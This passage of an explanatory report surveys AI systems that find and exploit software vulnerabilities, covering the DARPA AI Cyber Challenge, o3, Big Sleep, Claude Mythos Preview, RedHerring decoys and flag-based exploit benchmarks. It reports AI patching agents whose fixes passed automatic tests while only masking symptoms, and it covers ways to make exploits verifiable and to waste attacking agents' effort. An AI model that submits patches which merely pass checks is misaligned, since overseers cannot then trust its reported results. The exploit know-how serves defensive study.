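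The design resembles LLM-Modulo with a fuzzer as a second source of guesses. An input could come from a model, a fuzzer or both in turn, and it counted only if the organisers could reproduce the fault by running the harness on it. For C programs, the sanitizers described earlier determined in most cases whether a fault had occurred. Java manages memory itself, so its sanitizers look mainly for forbidden actions, such as running a command that came from the input file. Running out of time or memory could also count as a fault.

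### What an ordinary fuzzer found

To see which flaws were easy to find, Zhang and colleagues ran a plain parallel fuzzer on the harnesses that could reach the planted flaws. The fuzzer had 16 processor cores per harness for up to six hours. They ran the experiment three times, using 8,906 processor-hours, and counted a flaw as found if any run exposed it.

| | Planted flaws | Found by the fuzzer | Found only by competing systems | Found by neither |
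|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 | 2 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 34 | 22 | 7 |

The fuzzer did well in C partly because the organisers had made many of the C flaws easy to trigger. Most of the flaws they planted in Wireshark, the proxy program shadowsocks and the Linux component systemd were meant to test patching and the handling of duplicates. The Java programs often expected highly structured input, their standard starting files were poorer, and many of their flaws made the program hang or exhaust its memory, which fuzzers handle badly.

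Six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 of the 22 flaws that the fuzzer had missed. The evidence that language models were responsible is strong but indirect, because nobody ran the same systems with the models switched off, and some teams had added conventional improvements, such as large collections of sample files or better sanitizers for Java. However, Trail of Bits, Theori and Fuzzing Brain used little more than basic fuzzing and language models, and each found several of the flaws that the fuzzer had missed. The comparison also sets one fuzzer against the combined finds of seven systems, though it otherwise favours the fuzzer, which ran in controlled laboratory conditions and only on harnesses already known to lead to a flaw.

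Both sides had essentially the same verifier, since the fuzzer used the harnesses and settings of the final. A sanitizer could have confirmed all 22 of these flaws for the fuzzer too, if the fuzzer had produced the right inputs. So the gain came mainly from better proposed inputs. The models that proposed them now look old. Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* lists the models each team used most, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

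### Why random changes were not enough

Fifteen of the 22 flaws were in tasks that supplied a recent change to the code. A language model can read the change, identify the error and build an input aimed at it. A plain fuzzer cannot use the change, so part of the models' advantage came from this extra information. Conventional tools called directed fuzzers can make some use of it by steering inputs towards a chosen part of a program. Team Atlanta and 42-b3yond-6ug had directed fuzzers, but every flaw their systems found in these tasks was also found by at least one system without directed fuzzing.

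Triggering other flaws required following a strict **input format**. One flaw in curl, a program for transferring data, required messages in which each field gives its type and length before its content. If a fuzzer lengthens the content at random, the stated length becomes wrong, and curl may reject the message before reaching the flawed code. Another flaw required a PDF containing a particular kind of form, and a third required a valid spreadsheet. Random changes to a file rarely preserve this much structure. The competing systems worked out the format from the source code and wrote programs that generated valid files.

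A third group of flaws lay behind **logical constraints**, conditions that give the fuzzer no sign of progress until the input satisfies them, as when a program compares four bytes in a single step. In PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, the content that triggered one planted flaw had to be compressed. Changing one bit of compressed data usually corrupts everything after it, so a fuzzer is unlikely to get closer through small changes. A language model can write a script that prepares the content and then compresses it. Other flaws required text that matched a pattern, survived a change of character encoding or passed an arithmetic test.

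The models could manage only a limited number of such steps. Two flaws in curl defeated both the fuzzer and every competing system. One required the input to pass through a series of bitwise operations, and the other required encryption followed by a further encoding. A mistake at any stage produces gibberish, and the models' mistakes accumulated. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving the model tools to check the intermediate results. In the sceptic's terms, a model that can't simulate a cipher unaided needs a verifier for each step as well as for the final answer. This is one of the easier gaps to close, because a few lines of ordinary code can carry out the cipher exactly.

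### Valid proofs that the systems missed or threw away

Several flaws that a fuzzer could find still escaped most of the competitors, often because of problems in the systems' own checks. In all the cases below, systems missed real flaws, and no sanitizer reported a fault that wasn't there.

The simplest case was a wrong sanitizer. A planted flaw in dav1d, a video decoder, caused a signed integer overflow, which UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer reports but AddressSanitizer doesn't. Several systems included UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, but only Trail of Bits handled the flaw correctly.

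Another flaw, in systemd, caused a crash only when the program processed the same input a second time. The organisers ran each submitted input 100 times by default, so they would have accepted an input that triggered it, but systems that tested their candidates only once detected no crash and discarded valid proofs. A program can carry over information from one run of the harness to the next, so whether an input causes a crash can depend on earlier runs.

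Some systems found flaws but then merged them as duplicates. Shadowsocks had five separate overruns in one function that reads structured text, and they differed only in the line where the fault occurred. Systems that grouped reports by function or by general similarity treated the five as one.

Timeouts caused the most trouble. One PDFBox harness could reach six planted flaws, of which four made the program run far too long and two exhausted its memory. Timeout reports look almost identical, so the systems treated different flaws as the same one. An easily triggered timeout also kept interrupting the fuzzer before it could reach deeper flaws. A person would probably patch the first flaw temporarily and keep searching, but none of the seven systems tried this.

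Getting the check to run could also be difficult. The PDFBox tasks came with their own version of the Java fuzzer, which replaced the one the systems had installed. Another program started its fuzzer in an unusual way, and some systems failed to set it up. In the final, the systems had to set up every program without help, and even expert teams had not anticipated every case.

### How many flaws, and at what price

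Published counts of the planted flaws differ. Carney, who managed the competition for DARPA, first reported that the systems had found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%). DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) now carries a correction lowering the number planted to 63, which raises the percentages to 86% and 68%. The old total still appears, for example in a DARPA podcast. DARPA's announcement also describes the 68% as a share of the flaws found, but 43 is 68% of the 63 planted flaws and about 80% of the 54 found.

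All these figures combine the results of seven systems. Trail of Bits (2025) reports that its system found 28 flaws and patched 19. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Woodcock and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that also found 28 flaws and patched 14. Six of those 28 were previously unknown flaws that nobody had planted.

Real flaws turned up because the tasks used real programs. DARPA counted 18 when it announced the results, 6 in C and 12 in Java, along with 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems patched 12. The counts probably differ because DARPA published its figure while the organisers were still reporting flaws to maintainers, whereas Zhang and colleagues used the complete database. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, brought in outside specialists to verify the candidate flaws and report them.

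The 25 faults are real, but few look valuable to an attacker. Only two are buffer overflows, one in curl and one in Wireshark. Four are signed arithmetic overflows, and nearly all of the 15 in Java made a program exhaust its memory or the space it uses to track function calls. An outsider might be able to use such a fault to shut down a public service, but that is much less serious than taking control of a machine.

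Carney's slides define DARPA's figure of "$152 per task" as the cost of one success, which may be a proof, a patch, a judgement about an alarm or a bundle. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, which would pay for some 2,360 successes at that rate. But the study records only 590 submissions, right or wrong, after removing duplicates. DARPA therefore seems to have counted repeated proofs of the same flaw, of which Lacrosse alone submitted more than 1,200.

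Dividing the total by the 54 planted flaws found gives about $6,600 per flaw. This overestimates the cost for a single system, because seven teams were paying to find the same flaws. Trail of Bits spent $39,600 and found 28, or about $1,400 per flaw, including its patches. That is cheap compared with many professional security reviews, but it leaves out the cost of building the system, for which each finalist received $2 million, and the organisers' work in preparing tasks with harnesses and known boundaries.

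### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

A patch is much harder to check than an attack. If *P* is the original program and *B(P, x)* means that input *x* makes it break a rule, the claim behind a proof of vulnerability is

there is an *x* such that B(P, x)

One input settles it. A correct patch produces a new program *P′* for which two broader claims hold:

- for every *x* that could trigger the flaw, not B(P′, x)
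- for every legitimate *x*, P′ still does what P was supposed to do

No single run can prove either of these.

Zhang and colleagues measured how misleading automatic patch tests can be. They gave two agents, MultiRetrieval and Claude Code, a working proof for each of the 63 planted flaws, together with the sanitizer's report. MultiRetrieval, a simple patching tool from Team Atlanta's system, searches the code and proposes changes. Claude Code is Anthropic's general programming agent. Each patch had to compile, stop the known input from triggering the fault and pass the available tests of the program's normal functions. Two experts then read the patches that passed.

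MultiRetrieval produced patches that passed every automatic test for 57 flaws, but the experts rejected the patches for 26 of those flaws (45.6%). Claude Code's patches passed for 53 flaws, and the experts rejected those for 20 (37.7%). By the automatic tests alone, MultiRetrieval fixed 90% of the flaws and Claude Code fixed 84%. After expert review, the figures fell to 49% for MultiRetrieval and 52% for Claude Code, reversing their order.

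Some patches hid the symptom without fixing the cause. A common "fix" for an infinite loop, for example, was to stop it after a fixed number of iterations. Other patches blocked the path taken by the known input but left other paths open. In Mongoose, a networking library, the sanitizer's report pointed to the wrong file because the project combines its source files into one before compiling. The agents repaired that file and missed the combined one.

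The remaining errors changed what the program did. A patch to an image library produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, and no test covered the edges. Another rewrote links inside an archive when it should only have checked that they were safe. One removed an instruction that released memory, causing a leak. In Wireshark, several patches relied on the length stated in a packet because the agent lacked information about which lengths the program had already verified. A reviewer has to know what the program is meant to do to catch mistakes like these.

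The expert review took a person-week for each agent, while the model fees for the whole experiment were about $222 for MultiRetrieval and $120 for Claude Code. With current methods, checking a patch costs more than generating it, which is not the case for a proof of vulnerability.

The competing systems checked their patches more thoroughly than the two baseline agents did. Most tested a patch against several inputs that triggered the same flaw, and Shellphish also ran a fuzzer on the patched program for five minutes. Some asked a second model to look for superficial fixes. The organisers added a strong test by running each patch against every relevant proof from all seven teams. Zhang and colleagues put the share of wrong patches at 16% for Team Atlanta and 21% for Trail of Bits. Those figures come from the competition's accuracy scores, which also penalised redundant patches, so they aren't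 strictly comparable with the baselines' figures. All 11 of Shellphish's scored patches were accurate, but it may have submitted only the safest ones. The official count of 43 patched flaws is therefore less certain than the count of 54 found.

The same imbalance appeared when the organisers sent out 13 alarms, 8 real and 5 false, from a tool that analyses code without running it. A matching proof could confirm that an alarm was real, but no comparable check could show that one was false, so the teams that relied on proofs left most of the false alarms unanswered. Trail of Bits gave one verdict, which was correct. 42-b3yond-6ug used a language model to assess all 13 and was right about 10. Even a working proof could mislead if a system matched it to the wrong claim, as Team Atlanta's did with two of the false alarms.

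A system can sometimes patch a flaw without first finding an input that triggers it. Three systems fixed flaws in shadowsocks this way, because the same mistake occurred in five places and a model could recognise the pattern. This helps defenders, who may accept a sensible repair without a demonstration, whereas attackers gain nothing from a suspected flaw until they have an input that exploits it.

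### From planted flaws to real ones

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, and the final's tasks came neatly packaged. DARPA and ARPA-H therefore offered the finalists another $1.4 million to use their systems on important software outside the competition. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, reports that by the time this follow-up ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite. DARPA paid out $830,000 of the prize money.

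The teams had to change their systems to write reports for maintainers instead of a scoring program, and to handle a wider range of inputs. Trail of Bits built a new system for medical devices, whose software often comes only in compiled form, which is harder for language models to read than source code. Michael Brown of Trail of Bits said the systems had also become better at finding logic errors. These are mistakes in a program's rules for what to do, and conventional tools often miss them.

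The follow-up is good evidence that the method works on software nobody has prepared for it. It is weaker evidence about efficiency, because the published total doesn't include how many reports were wrong or how much human work each one took. FuzzingBrain, the fourth-placed team's project, gives a little more detail about its work after the final, listing 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects. Maintainers have confirmed 43 of those vulnerabilities and patched 36.

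## Agents that read code and test their own suspicions

The systems in the AI Cyber Challenge combined language models with fuzzers. A model can also look for bugs the way a human reviewer does, by reading the code and identifying where it might go wrong. The value of a suspected bug depends heavily on whether a person or program then tests it.

### Reading without running

*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* (Heelan, 2025) describes a trial in which OpenAI's o3 read source code but had no tools and could not run anything. (A CVE number is the public identifier of a known vulnerability.) Sean Heelan, a security researcher, had already found a flaw by hand in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. Its login code could free a user's record and then use it again. He gave o3 about 3,300 lines containing this flaw, told it to look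 for that type of fault and to report nothing rather than risk a false alarm, and repeated the request 100 times.

By Heelan's count, o3 found the flaw in 8 runs, saw nothing wrong in 66 and made a false report in 28. Those figures add up to 102 rather than 100, so at least one must be slightly off, but false reports outnumbered true ones by more than three to one. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 never did. When Heelan enlarged the input to about 12,000 lines, o3 found the flaw in only 1 of 100 runs.

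But the other reports from those longer runs included a real flaw that Heelan hadn't known about. The code for logging off freed the user's record even though a second connection to the same session might still be using it. Heelan put the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50.

Heelan could recognise the one good report because he had just been auditing the same code. A crash would have been hard to use in place of his judgement, since this fault appears only when two of the program's threads happen to run in an unlucky order. Some of o3's reports also showed that Heelan's own proposed fix for the login flaw left a similar gap open, which he had missed. He admits that with so many false reports he might not have read each one carefully enough to notice.

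A reader objected under the post that o3 understands nothing and that the flaw it found closely resembled the one Heelan had started from. Heelan replied that he would say the same of a fuzzer that solved the problem, and that someone who can verify the answers can tolerate a model that produces 99% nonsense. His reply concedes much of the sceptic's view of language models and relies entirely on the verifier, as LLM-Modulo does.

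Without a verifier, whoever receives a bug report has to check whether it is real. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* describes the mixed record of AI-assisted bug reports, many of which have brought open-source projects false alarms and extra work. The maintainers of curl still had to sort through reports from Anthropic's much stronger Mythos model. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recounts the experience of curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, with five findings. Three were false, one was a bug without security consequences, and one was a vulnerability.

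### Naptime and Big Sleep

Project Zero, Google's team for finding zero-days, gave a language model tools to test its ideas. Its first framework for this, Naptime, improved on the best known scores on a Meta security benchmark. In 2024 the project became Big Sleep, a collaboration with Google DeepMind. That November, Project Zero announced the agent's first real discovery, a flaw in the database engine SQLite.

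Big Sleep's agent could look up parts of the source in a code browser and run the program in a debugger on an input it had written. The debugger could pause at a chosen function and returned any error messages. When the agent believed it had succeeded, it filed a report that included the input.

The team did not ask for just any flaw in SQLite. It gave the agent a recent change to the code and asked for related problems that might remain. Human researchers call this variant analysis, and attackers use it too, because a mistake that somebody has fixed in one place often survives in another. The successful run, with Gemini 1.5 Pro, went roughly as follows:

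1. The agent read the change and guessed that SQLite might mishandle certain conditions in a database query.
2. It adapted a test that came with the change and ran it, but the program stopped with an error because this build lacked a module the test needed.
3. It searched the source for a built-in substitute and wrote a new query around that.
4. The program crashed, in a different function from the one the agent had been trying to reach.
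5. The agent worked out the cause from the crash, wrote a query aimed at exactly that fault and watched it crash the program.

The theory behind the first four steps was vague, and the flaw differed slightly from the one the agent was looking for. According to the team, the agent explained the problem much better after the crash than before it. A system with an accurate world model might have predicted the failure from the code, but this agent had only a rough idea, which it corrected by running the program.

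The flaw came from a sentinel, an ordinary-looking value that programmers reserve for a special meaning. SQLite identifies the columns of a table by number and uses −1 for the row's own identifier. One function used this number to calculate a position in a short list without allowing for −1, so it wrote to memory just before the list began.

The program stopped at an **assertion**, a line that halts execution if a stated condition is false. SQLite's developers had put it directly before the bad write. Release builds leave assertions out, and when the team tested a release build, the write went ahead and corrupted a pointer, which the team considered probably exploitable. The agent's crash came from a debugging build, so people had to establish what it meant for users. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw on the day they received the report, before any official release contained it.

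The team also investigated why fuzzers had missed such a simple crash, and found that the reason was partly the harnesses. OSS-Fuzz built SQLite without the extension that contained the faulty function, and another harness used an older version of the function without the fault. The team then ran AFL on the same program that the agent had tested, with sample inputs that contained the two essential keywords, but it found nothing in 150 processor-hours. Adding the keywords to AFL's dictionary did not make the search quick either. AFL would have found the crash quickly only if it had started from a sample very close to the crashing query, apparently because code coverage gave it little guidance.

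That comparison makes the agent look somewhat better than it is, because AFL is poorly suited to a text language as strict as SQL. The Big Sleep team thought that a fuzzer designed for the target would probably be at least as effective as its agent.

A second SQLite flaw, in 2025, attracted more attention because attackers already knew about it. According to The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, Google's threat intelligence group had found signs that attackers were preparing to exploit a vulnerability but could not tell which one. It passed these clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate the flaw. Google believes this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a vulnerability. The company did not reveal the clues, so outsiders cannot judge how much the clues had narrowed the search.

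Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' hacking skills, reports in *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* that Big Sleep's public tracker listed more than 70 vulnerabilities by late 2025, in projects such as SQLite, FFmpeg, curl and Redis. Irregular had also found three zero-days unintentionally when it expanded its tests of language models to more realistic software.

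### From CyberGym to Firefox

Researchers often measure this skill with CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known vulnerabilities that agents must reproduce. Anthropic observed in late 2025 that its Claude Opus 4.5 was close to solving all of them. Searching for vulnerabilities is harder than reproducing them, and in the Revelio comparison, Claude Code missed nearly half of the known flaws despite using newer models. CyberGym has also led to 34 new discoveries, according to *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

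Anthropic wanted a harder test and chose Mozilla's Firefox, which has been fuzzed and reviewed for decades. Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced many old Firefox vulnerabilities, but it might have read about them during training. So in early 2026, Anthropic asked the model to find new ones in the current version.

After twenty minutes, Claude reported a use of freed memory in the browser's JavaScript engine, the component that runs code from web pages. One researcher reproduced the fault on a separate virtual machine running the latest release, and two others then confirmed it. By the time they had filed the report, Claude had produced fifty more distinct inputs that crashed the engine. Mozilla asked for all the findings in bulk, including crashes that Anthropic had not validated and whose security relevance was uncertain.

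That request was reasonable here, though it would have been reckless with reports like o3's, because each report contained a small test case that an engineer could run quickly to check it. Mozilla's engineers began fixing the bugs within hours. Anthropic credits "task verifiers", its term for trusted tools that let an agent check while it works whether its output achieves the goal.

Over two weeks, Claude scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files, and Anthropic submitted 112 separate reports. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) states that all 112 were true positives. Mozilla rated 22 of them as vulnerabilities, 14 of those as high severity, and classed the other 90 as ordinary bugs. The reports were therefore 100% accurate as a list of bugs, about 20% accurate as a list of vulnerabilities and 12.5% accurate as a list of high-severity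 vulnerabilities.

The 90 ordinary bugs included some assertion failures of the kind fuzzers also find. An attacker who triggers one may only crash someone's browser. To separate the 22 security flaws from the ordinary bugs, Mozilla's engineers had to know what data an outsider controls when the bug occurs and what the browser would do next, neither of which appears in a crash report. An attacker needs still more to build a working exploit, and in a separate test Claude turned these flaws into working exploits only twice.

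The 22 vulnerabilities are still an impressive result. The 14 serious ones equal almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities Mozilla fixed in Firefox during 2025. Mozilla also reports that the model found types of logic error that fuzzers had missed.

### How Mythos Preview checks its findings

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that it initially gave only to selected organisations. Carlini and colleagues describe a simple search process. A model first rates each file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file of constants gets a 1, and one that reads data from the internet gets a 5. Separate copies of the agent then start from different files, each on an isolated machine that holds the program and its source code.

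Each agent reads the code, forms a suspicion and runs the program to confirm or reject it, adding diagnostic code or using a debugger if needed. It then either reports no flaw or submits an input that triggers the flaw, with instructions for reproducing the result. Another copy of Mythos Preview judges whether the reported flaw is real and interesting, mainly to filter out real flaws that are too obscure to matter much. In the LLM-Modulo scheme, the program run would be a hard critic and this reviewer a soft one.

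Most of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues discuss are memory errors, partly because AddressSanitizer makes those easy to verify. They report no false positives among the memory errors found in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. One of these errors was 16 years old. FFmpeg divides each video frame into slices and records in a table which slice each block of the picture belongs to. The table's entries have 16 bits, and the value 65,535 means that the block belongs to no slice. The slice counter can go higher than that, so a frame with enough slices has one numbered 65,535. FFmpeg then treats a nonexistent block as part of the picture and writes outside its memory.

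Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of its programme for securing important software, adds that automated tests had run the faulty line five million times. Ordinary videos use only a few slices per frame, so the line had always behaved correctly. But someone who reads the code and notices the two different number sizes has a reason to try 65,536 slices. Carlini and colleagues think the flaw would be difficult to exploit, so it is a better example of good guessing than of danger.

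Anthropic also measures its models with a graded crash test. Each model gets one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about 1,000 OSS-Fuzz projects, and the worst crash it causes is graded from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (full control over what the program executes next). Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached level 1 in 150 to 175 cases, level 2 in about 100 and level 3 once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at levels 1 and 2, a few at levels 3 and 4, and ten at level 5. Anthropic made these measurements itself, but crashes leave much less room for generous grading than written answers do.

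Anthropic hired outside professional reviewers. In the first 198 reports they examined, their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. The 89% figure measures agreement about how serious the findings were, not the share that were real.

### Estimated, confirmed and fixed

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations and used it to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. At launch, Anthropic reported thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities, but almost all of these were the model's own estimates. Maintainers had by then fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities.

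A 22 May 2026 update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), separates the stages for findings that the model rated high or critical. Anthropic (2026) has since published totals for all severities on a disclosure dashboard that includes findings by its other Claude models.

| Stage | High or critical, 22 May 2026 | All severities, 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's estimate | 6,202 | 37,966 |
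| Findings under human review so far | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Real, according to reviewers | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Real and high or critical | 1,094 | – |
| Reports to maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |
| Known patches | 75 | 629 |

Reviewers accepted 90.6% of the findings in the May sample and 94.2% of those in the November total. Both rates are high but below the perfect record that Anthropic claims for memory errors. Some of the difference is probably because the scans also produced findings that a sanitizer cannot confirm, such as missing login checks and forged certificates. "Real" is also a generous label here, since it includes flaws that somebody else had already reported and flaws that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because outsiders can't normally reach the code.

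The rows of the table are not successive subsets. Of the 5,087 reports sent by November, 3,225 went directly to maintainers without an independent check, in some cases at the maintainers' request. Only 1,862 of the 6,009 confirmed findings had been reported after review. Anthropic says it has lacked the capacity to report many flaws that reviewers have already confirmed.

Severity estimates have held up less well than the flaws themselves. In the May sample, reviewers accepted 1,587 findings as real but only 1,094, or 62% of those they examined, as high or critical. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck later compared ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them as high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers may use a stricter standard than hired reviewers, but they also know better how people use their software.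 A reported count of "critical" flaws found by a model is therefore likely to be substantially too high, even when almost every flaw is real.

Patches have come slowly. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) reproduces the totals of 22 May, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities and knew of 97 patches. By November, the patched share had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch had grown from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Anthropic's update gives several reasons for the low share in May. Maintainers usually have 90 days before details become public, some fix flaws without announcing it, and many are overloaded. A few had asked the company to slow down. By November, the 90-day period could no longer explain most of the older cases.

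Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) found the low number of patches suspicious and objected that outsiders had to take the company's word for the rest. Anthropic partly addresses this with a ledger of hashes, short fingerprints that it computes from the details of each finding. When it publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash to check whether they have changed, though a match does not show that the finding was correct.

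Garrity's audit of that ledger, about five months into the project, gives Schneier's complaint some support. The ledger listed 202 findings as fixed and 245 as withdrawn, while the dashboard showed 421 patches. Withdrawn findings aren't necessarily false, and the ledger may have been out of date, but Garrity had reason to question the advertised accuracy. He also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Those should not count towards Anthropic's total, which includes only patches that follow a report, according to its *About this dashboard*.

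Results inside companies are easier to interpret. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, so the same organisation judged the flaws and repaired them. Glasswing's partners together claim to have found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws, but they have not published a comparable breakdown.

The backlog consists of the human work that follows a crash. Someone has to reproduce the fault independently, judge its severity, look for duplicates, write a report and design a fix. An attacker who wants one usable flaw can skip most of this.

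### What it costs to settle a suspicion

It is misleading to say that these checks take little work without specifying which work is included. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (not the group that reconstructed the AI Cyber Challenge) measured how agents divide their time. They collected 300 runs in which Qwen3.8-Flash, a small Chinese model, searched OSS-Fuzz projects for vulnerabilities. A second copy of the model labelled each step as forming a hypothesis, verifying one or doing something else.

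The agents spent 73.8% of their running time verifying hypotheses and 7.3% forming them. On average, verifying a hypothesis cost 11.1 times as much as forming one. The agents formed 9,551 hypotheses, began to verify 7,301 and abandoned 4,576 of those attempts (63%) without reaching a conclusion.

This is compatible with the claim that checking is easy in software, because Zhang and colleagues count everything between a suspicion and its resolution as verification. To build the witness, the agent traces data from one function to the next, works out whether an outsider can reach the suspect line, and tries to construct an input that triggers the fault. Running the finished input against a sanitizer is a small final step, and it is still easy in the sense that matters for LLM-Modulo. The 63% of abandoned attempts fit this reading, because an agent that never builds a witness has nothing to run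 against the sanitizer.

The exact ratio is uncertain. The 73.8% figure is an upper bound because the researchers counted steps that could belong to either category as verification. A language model assigned the labels. All the runs used a single model, and a model that is better at programming might need less time to build each input.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD in a run that cost less than $50. Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because no one could know in advance which run would succeed. The whole search took a thousand runs and cost nearly $20,000, though it also produced several dozen other findings.

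### Decoys that use up the search

If most of an agent's effort goes into building witnesses, a defender can try to waste that effort. Zhang and colleagues did this with RedHerring, a tool that adds harmless decoys to a program's source code. Each decoy is modelled on a real vulnerability and looks like a path from outside data to a dangerous operation. The operation never runs because it is behind a condition that no input can satisfy.

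The difficulty is to make the condition impossible without making that obvious. One of RedHerring's four methods relies on the difficulty of factoring. A small version of the condition might demand a whole number *x* such that

x² leaves remainder 6 when divided by 77

No square number leaves remainder 6 when divided by 77, and anyone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can prove it. A number that leaves remainder 6 when divided by 77 also leaves 6 when divided by 7, but squares divided by 7 leave only 0, 1, 2 or 4. Someone who doesn't know the factors can still square every number from 0 to 76 and check the remainders. The numbers in RedHerring have more than 600 digits, too many for that kind of search, and nobody knows an efficient way to settle the question without factoring them. The defender keeps the two factors secret and can use them to check instantly that the decoy is safe.

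Zhang and colleagues placed five decoys in each of 70 test cases from 33 projects. Five open-weight models searched the original and altered code for vulnerabilities, with three hours for each run. A verification server replayed every input against a sanitizer build and counted the distinct crashes. The decoys reduced the number of real vulnerabilities found by 38.7% (GLM-5.3) to 60.4% (Qwen3.8-Flash). Agents devoted between 31% and 52% of their output to the decoys, and the models that devoted the most had the largest drops in real vulnerabilities found.

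Warning Qwen3.8-Flash in the prompt that the code might contain decoys helped only partly. The agent spent less effort on the decoys but still found 37.2% fewer vulnerabilities than an agent given the same warning and no decoys. The warning also reduced discoveries in the unaltered code, presumably because the model dismissed some genuine flaws as traps. In one run, the agent explicitly suspected a decoy but kept returning to it and submitted five inputs that failed.

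Other versions of the decoys suggest that the hard always-false condition and the imitation vulnerability both matter. Replacing the condition with an ordinary always-false one weakened the effect, as did removing the imitation vulnerability. The agent used a lot of output on code that looked harmless, but this code had the smallest effect on its discoveries because the agent read it without forming a suspicion to test.

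RedHerring's effect on the strongest attackers is unknown, because the researchers left out Claude and GPT models, which refused the task. They also ran each configuration only once. The defence increased running time by less than 1%, but it enlarged the source code by 13.8% on average, and maintainers would have to work around passages written to mislead.

The decoys delayed the agents but could not corrupt the final check. The dangerous operation behind each decoy never runs, so no input could make it crash, and the server could not accept a decoy as a real vulnerability.

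## Checking that an exploit works: flags, shells and protected files

Many crashes are useless to an attacker, so a test for exploits checks for an action that the program's owner forbids, such as reading a protected file. The program must never perform this action in normal use, and a machine must be able to detect it.

An exploit can sometimes work even though the known input doesn't crash the program that people use. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the supplied input stopped only a debugging build of V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The release build raised a harmless error. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 turned the underlying flaw into an exploit that ran a program of the model's choice, though the researchers had switched off several defences.

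### Two proofs for a contest without judges

In the final of DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, machines attacked programs that other machines defended, and the scoring was automatic. DARPA's *Understanding Proofs of Vulnerability in CFE* describes the two kinds of proof that the scoring system accepted.

One was control of the processor's state. A processor keeps the address of its next instruction in a slot called the instruction pointer, and the numbers it is working on in other slots called registers. The attack first specified which bits it could control, at least 20 in the instruction pointer and at least 20 in one register. The scoring system sent back values for those bits, and the attack had to make the program crash with those values in place. If the values are random, an uncontrolled crash has at most 1 chance in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, of matching them.

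The other proof was disclosure of secret memory. The scoring system filled a region of the program's memory with random bytes and gave the attack the region's location. The attack had to return a few consecutive bytes from anywhere in that region (four, according to DARPA's *Submitting a Challenge Binary*). Four bytes have about 4.3 billion possible values, but a guess can match at any position. If the region is an ordinary page of 4,096 bytes, it has 4,093 positions where a match could start, so a blind guess succeeds about once in a million tries.

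The scoring system chose the values, so an attacker could not prepare the answer in advance. But neither proof is a complete attack. An attacker who can redirect a program has not yet run any code in it, and the four bytes themselves are worthless, though a similar flaw in a real program might reveal a password. The targets were also artificial programs that DARPA had hired people to write for the contest.

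### What makes a flag good evidence

A flag works like the secret memory, but testers can put it anywhere that only the attack they care about could reach. Capturing the flag is good evidence that the attack worked if the flag is unguessable, new for each run and inaccessible to the agent by any other route.

The first two conditions are easy to meet. A flag of 16 random letters has 26¹⁶ possible values, or about 4 × 10²², which is far too many to guess. Generating a new flag for every run prevents the agent from using one it saw in a published solution during training or in notes from an earlier attempt. Keeping the flag out of reach is harder, because the testers must close every legitimate route to it.

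In ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 known vulnerabilities, the agent works on one machine and attacks a program on another. Each target generates its own flag. For ordinary programs, a small helper with administrator's rights can print the flag, but only an attacker who runs code inside the target can start it. For the V8 tasks, Wang and colleagues removed the test version's convenience functions for opening files and running commands. For tasks on the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, the flag is on a disk that even an administrator inside the agent's restricted environment can't read.

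A flag is weaker evidence than the witness in the factoring example, because it proves an attack only if the agent could not have obtained the flag any other way. Testers can reduce this problem by collecting the exploit itself and running it on a clean copy of the target with a new secret, which makes a flag obtained some other way useless.

### Forty exploits for one flaw

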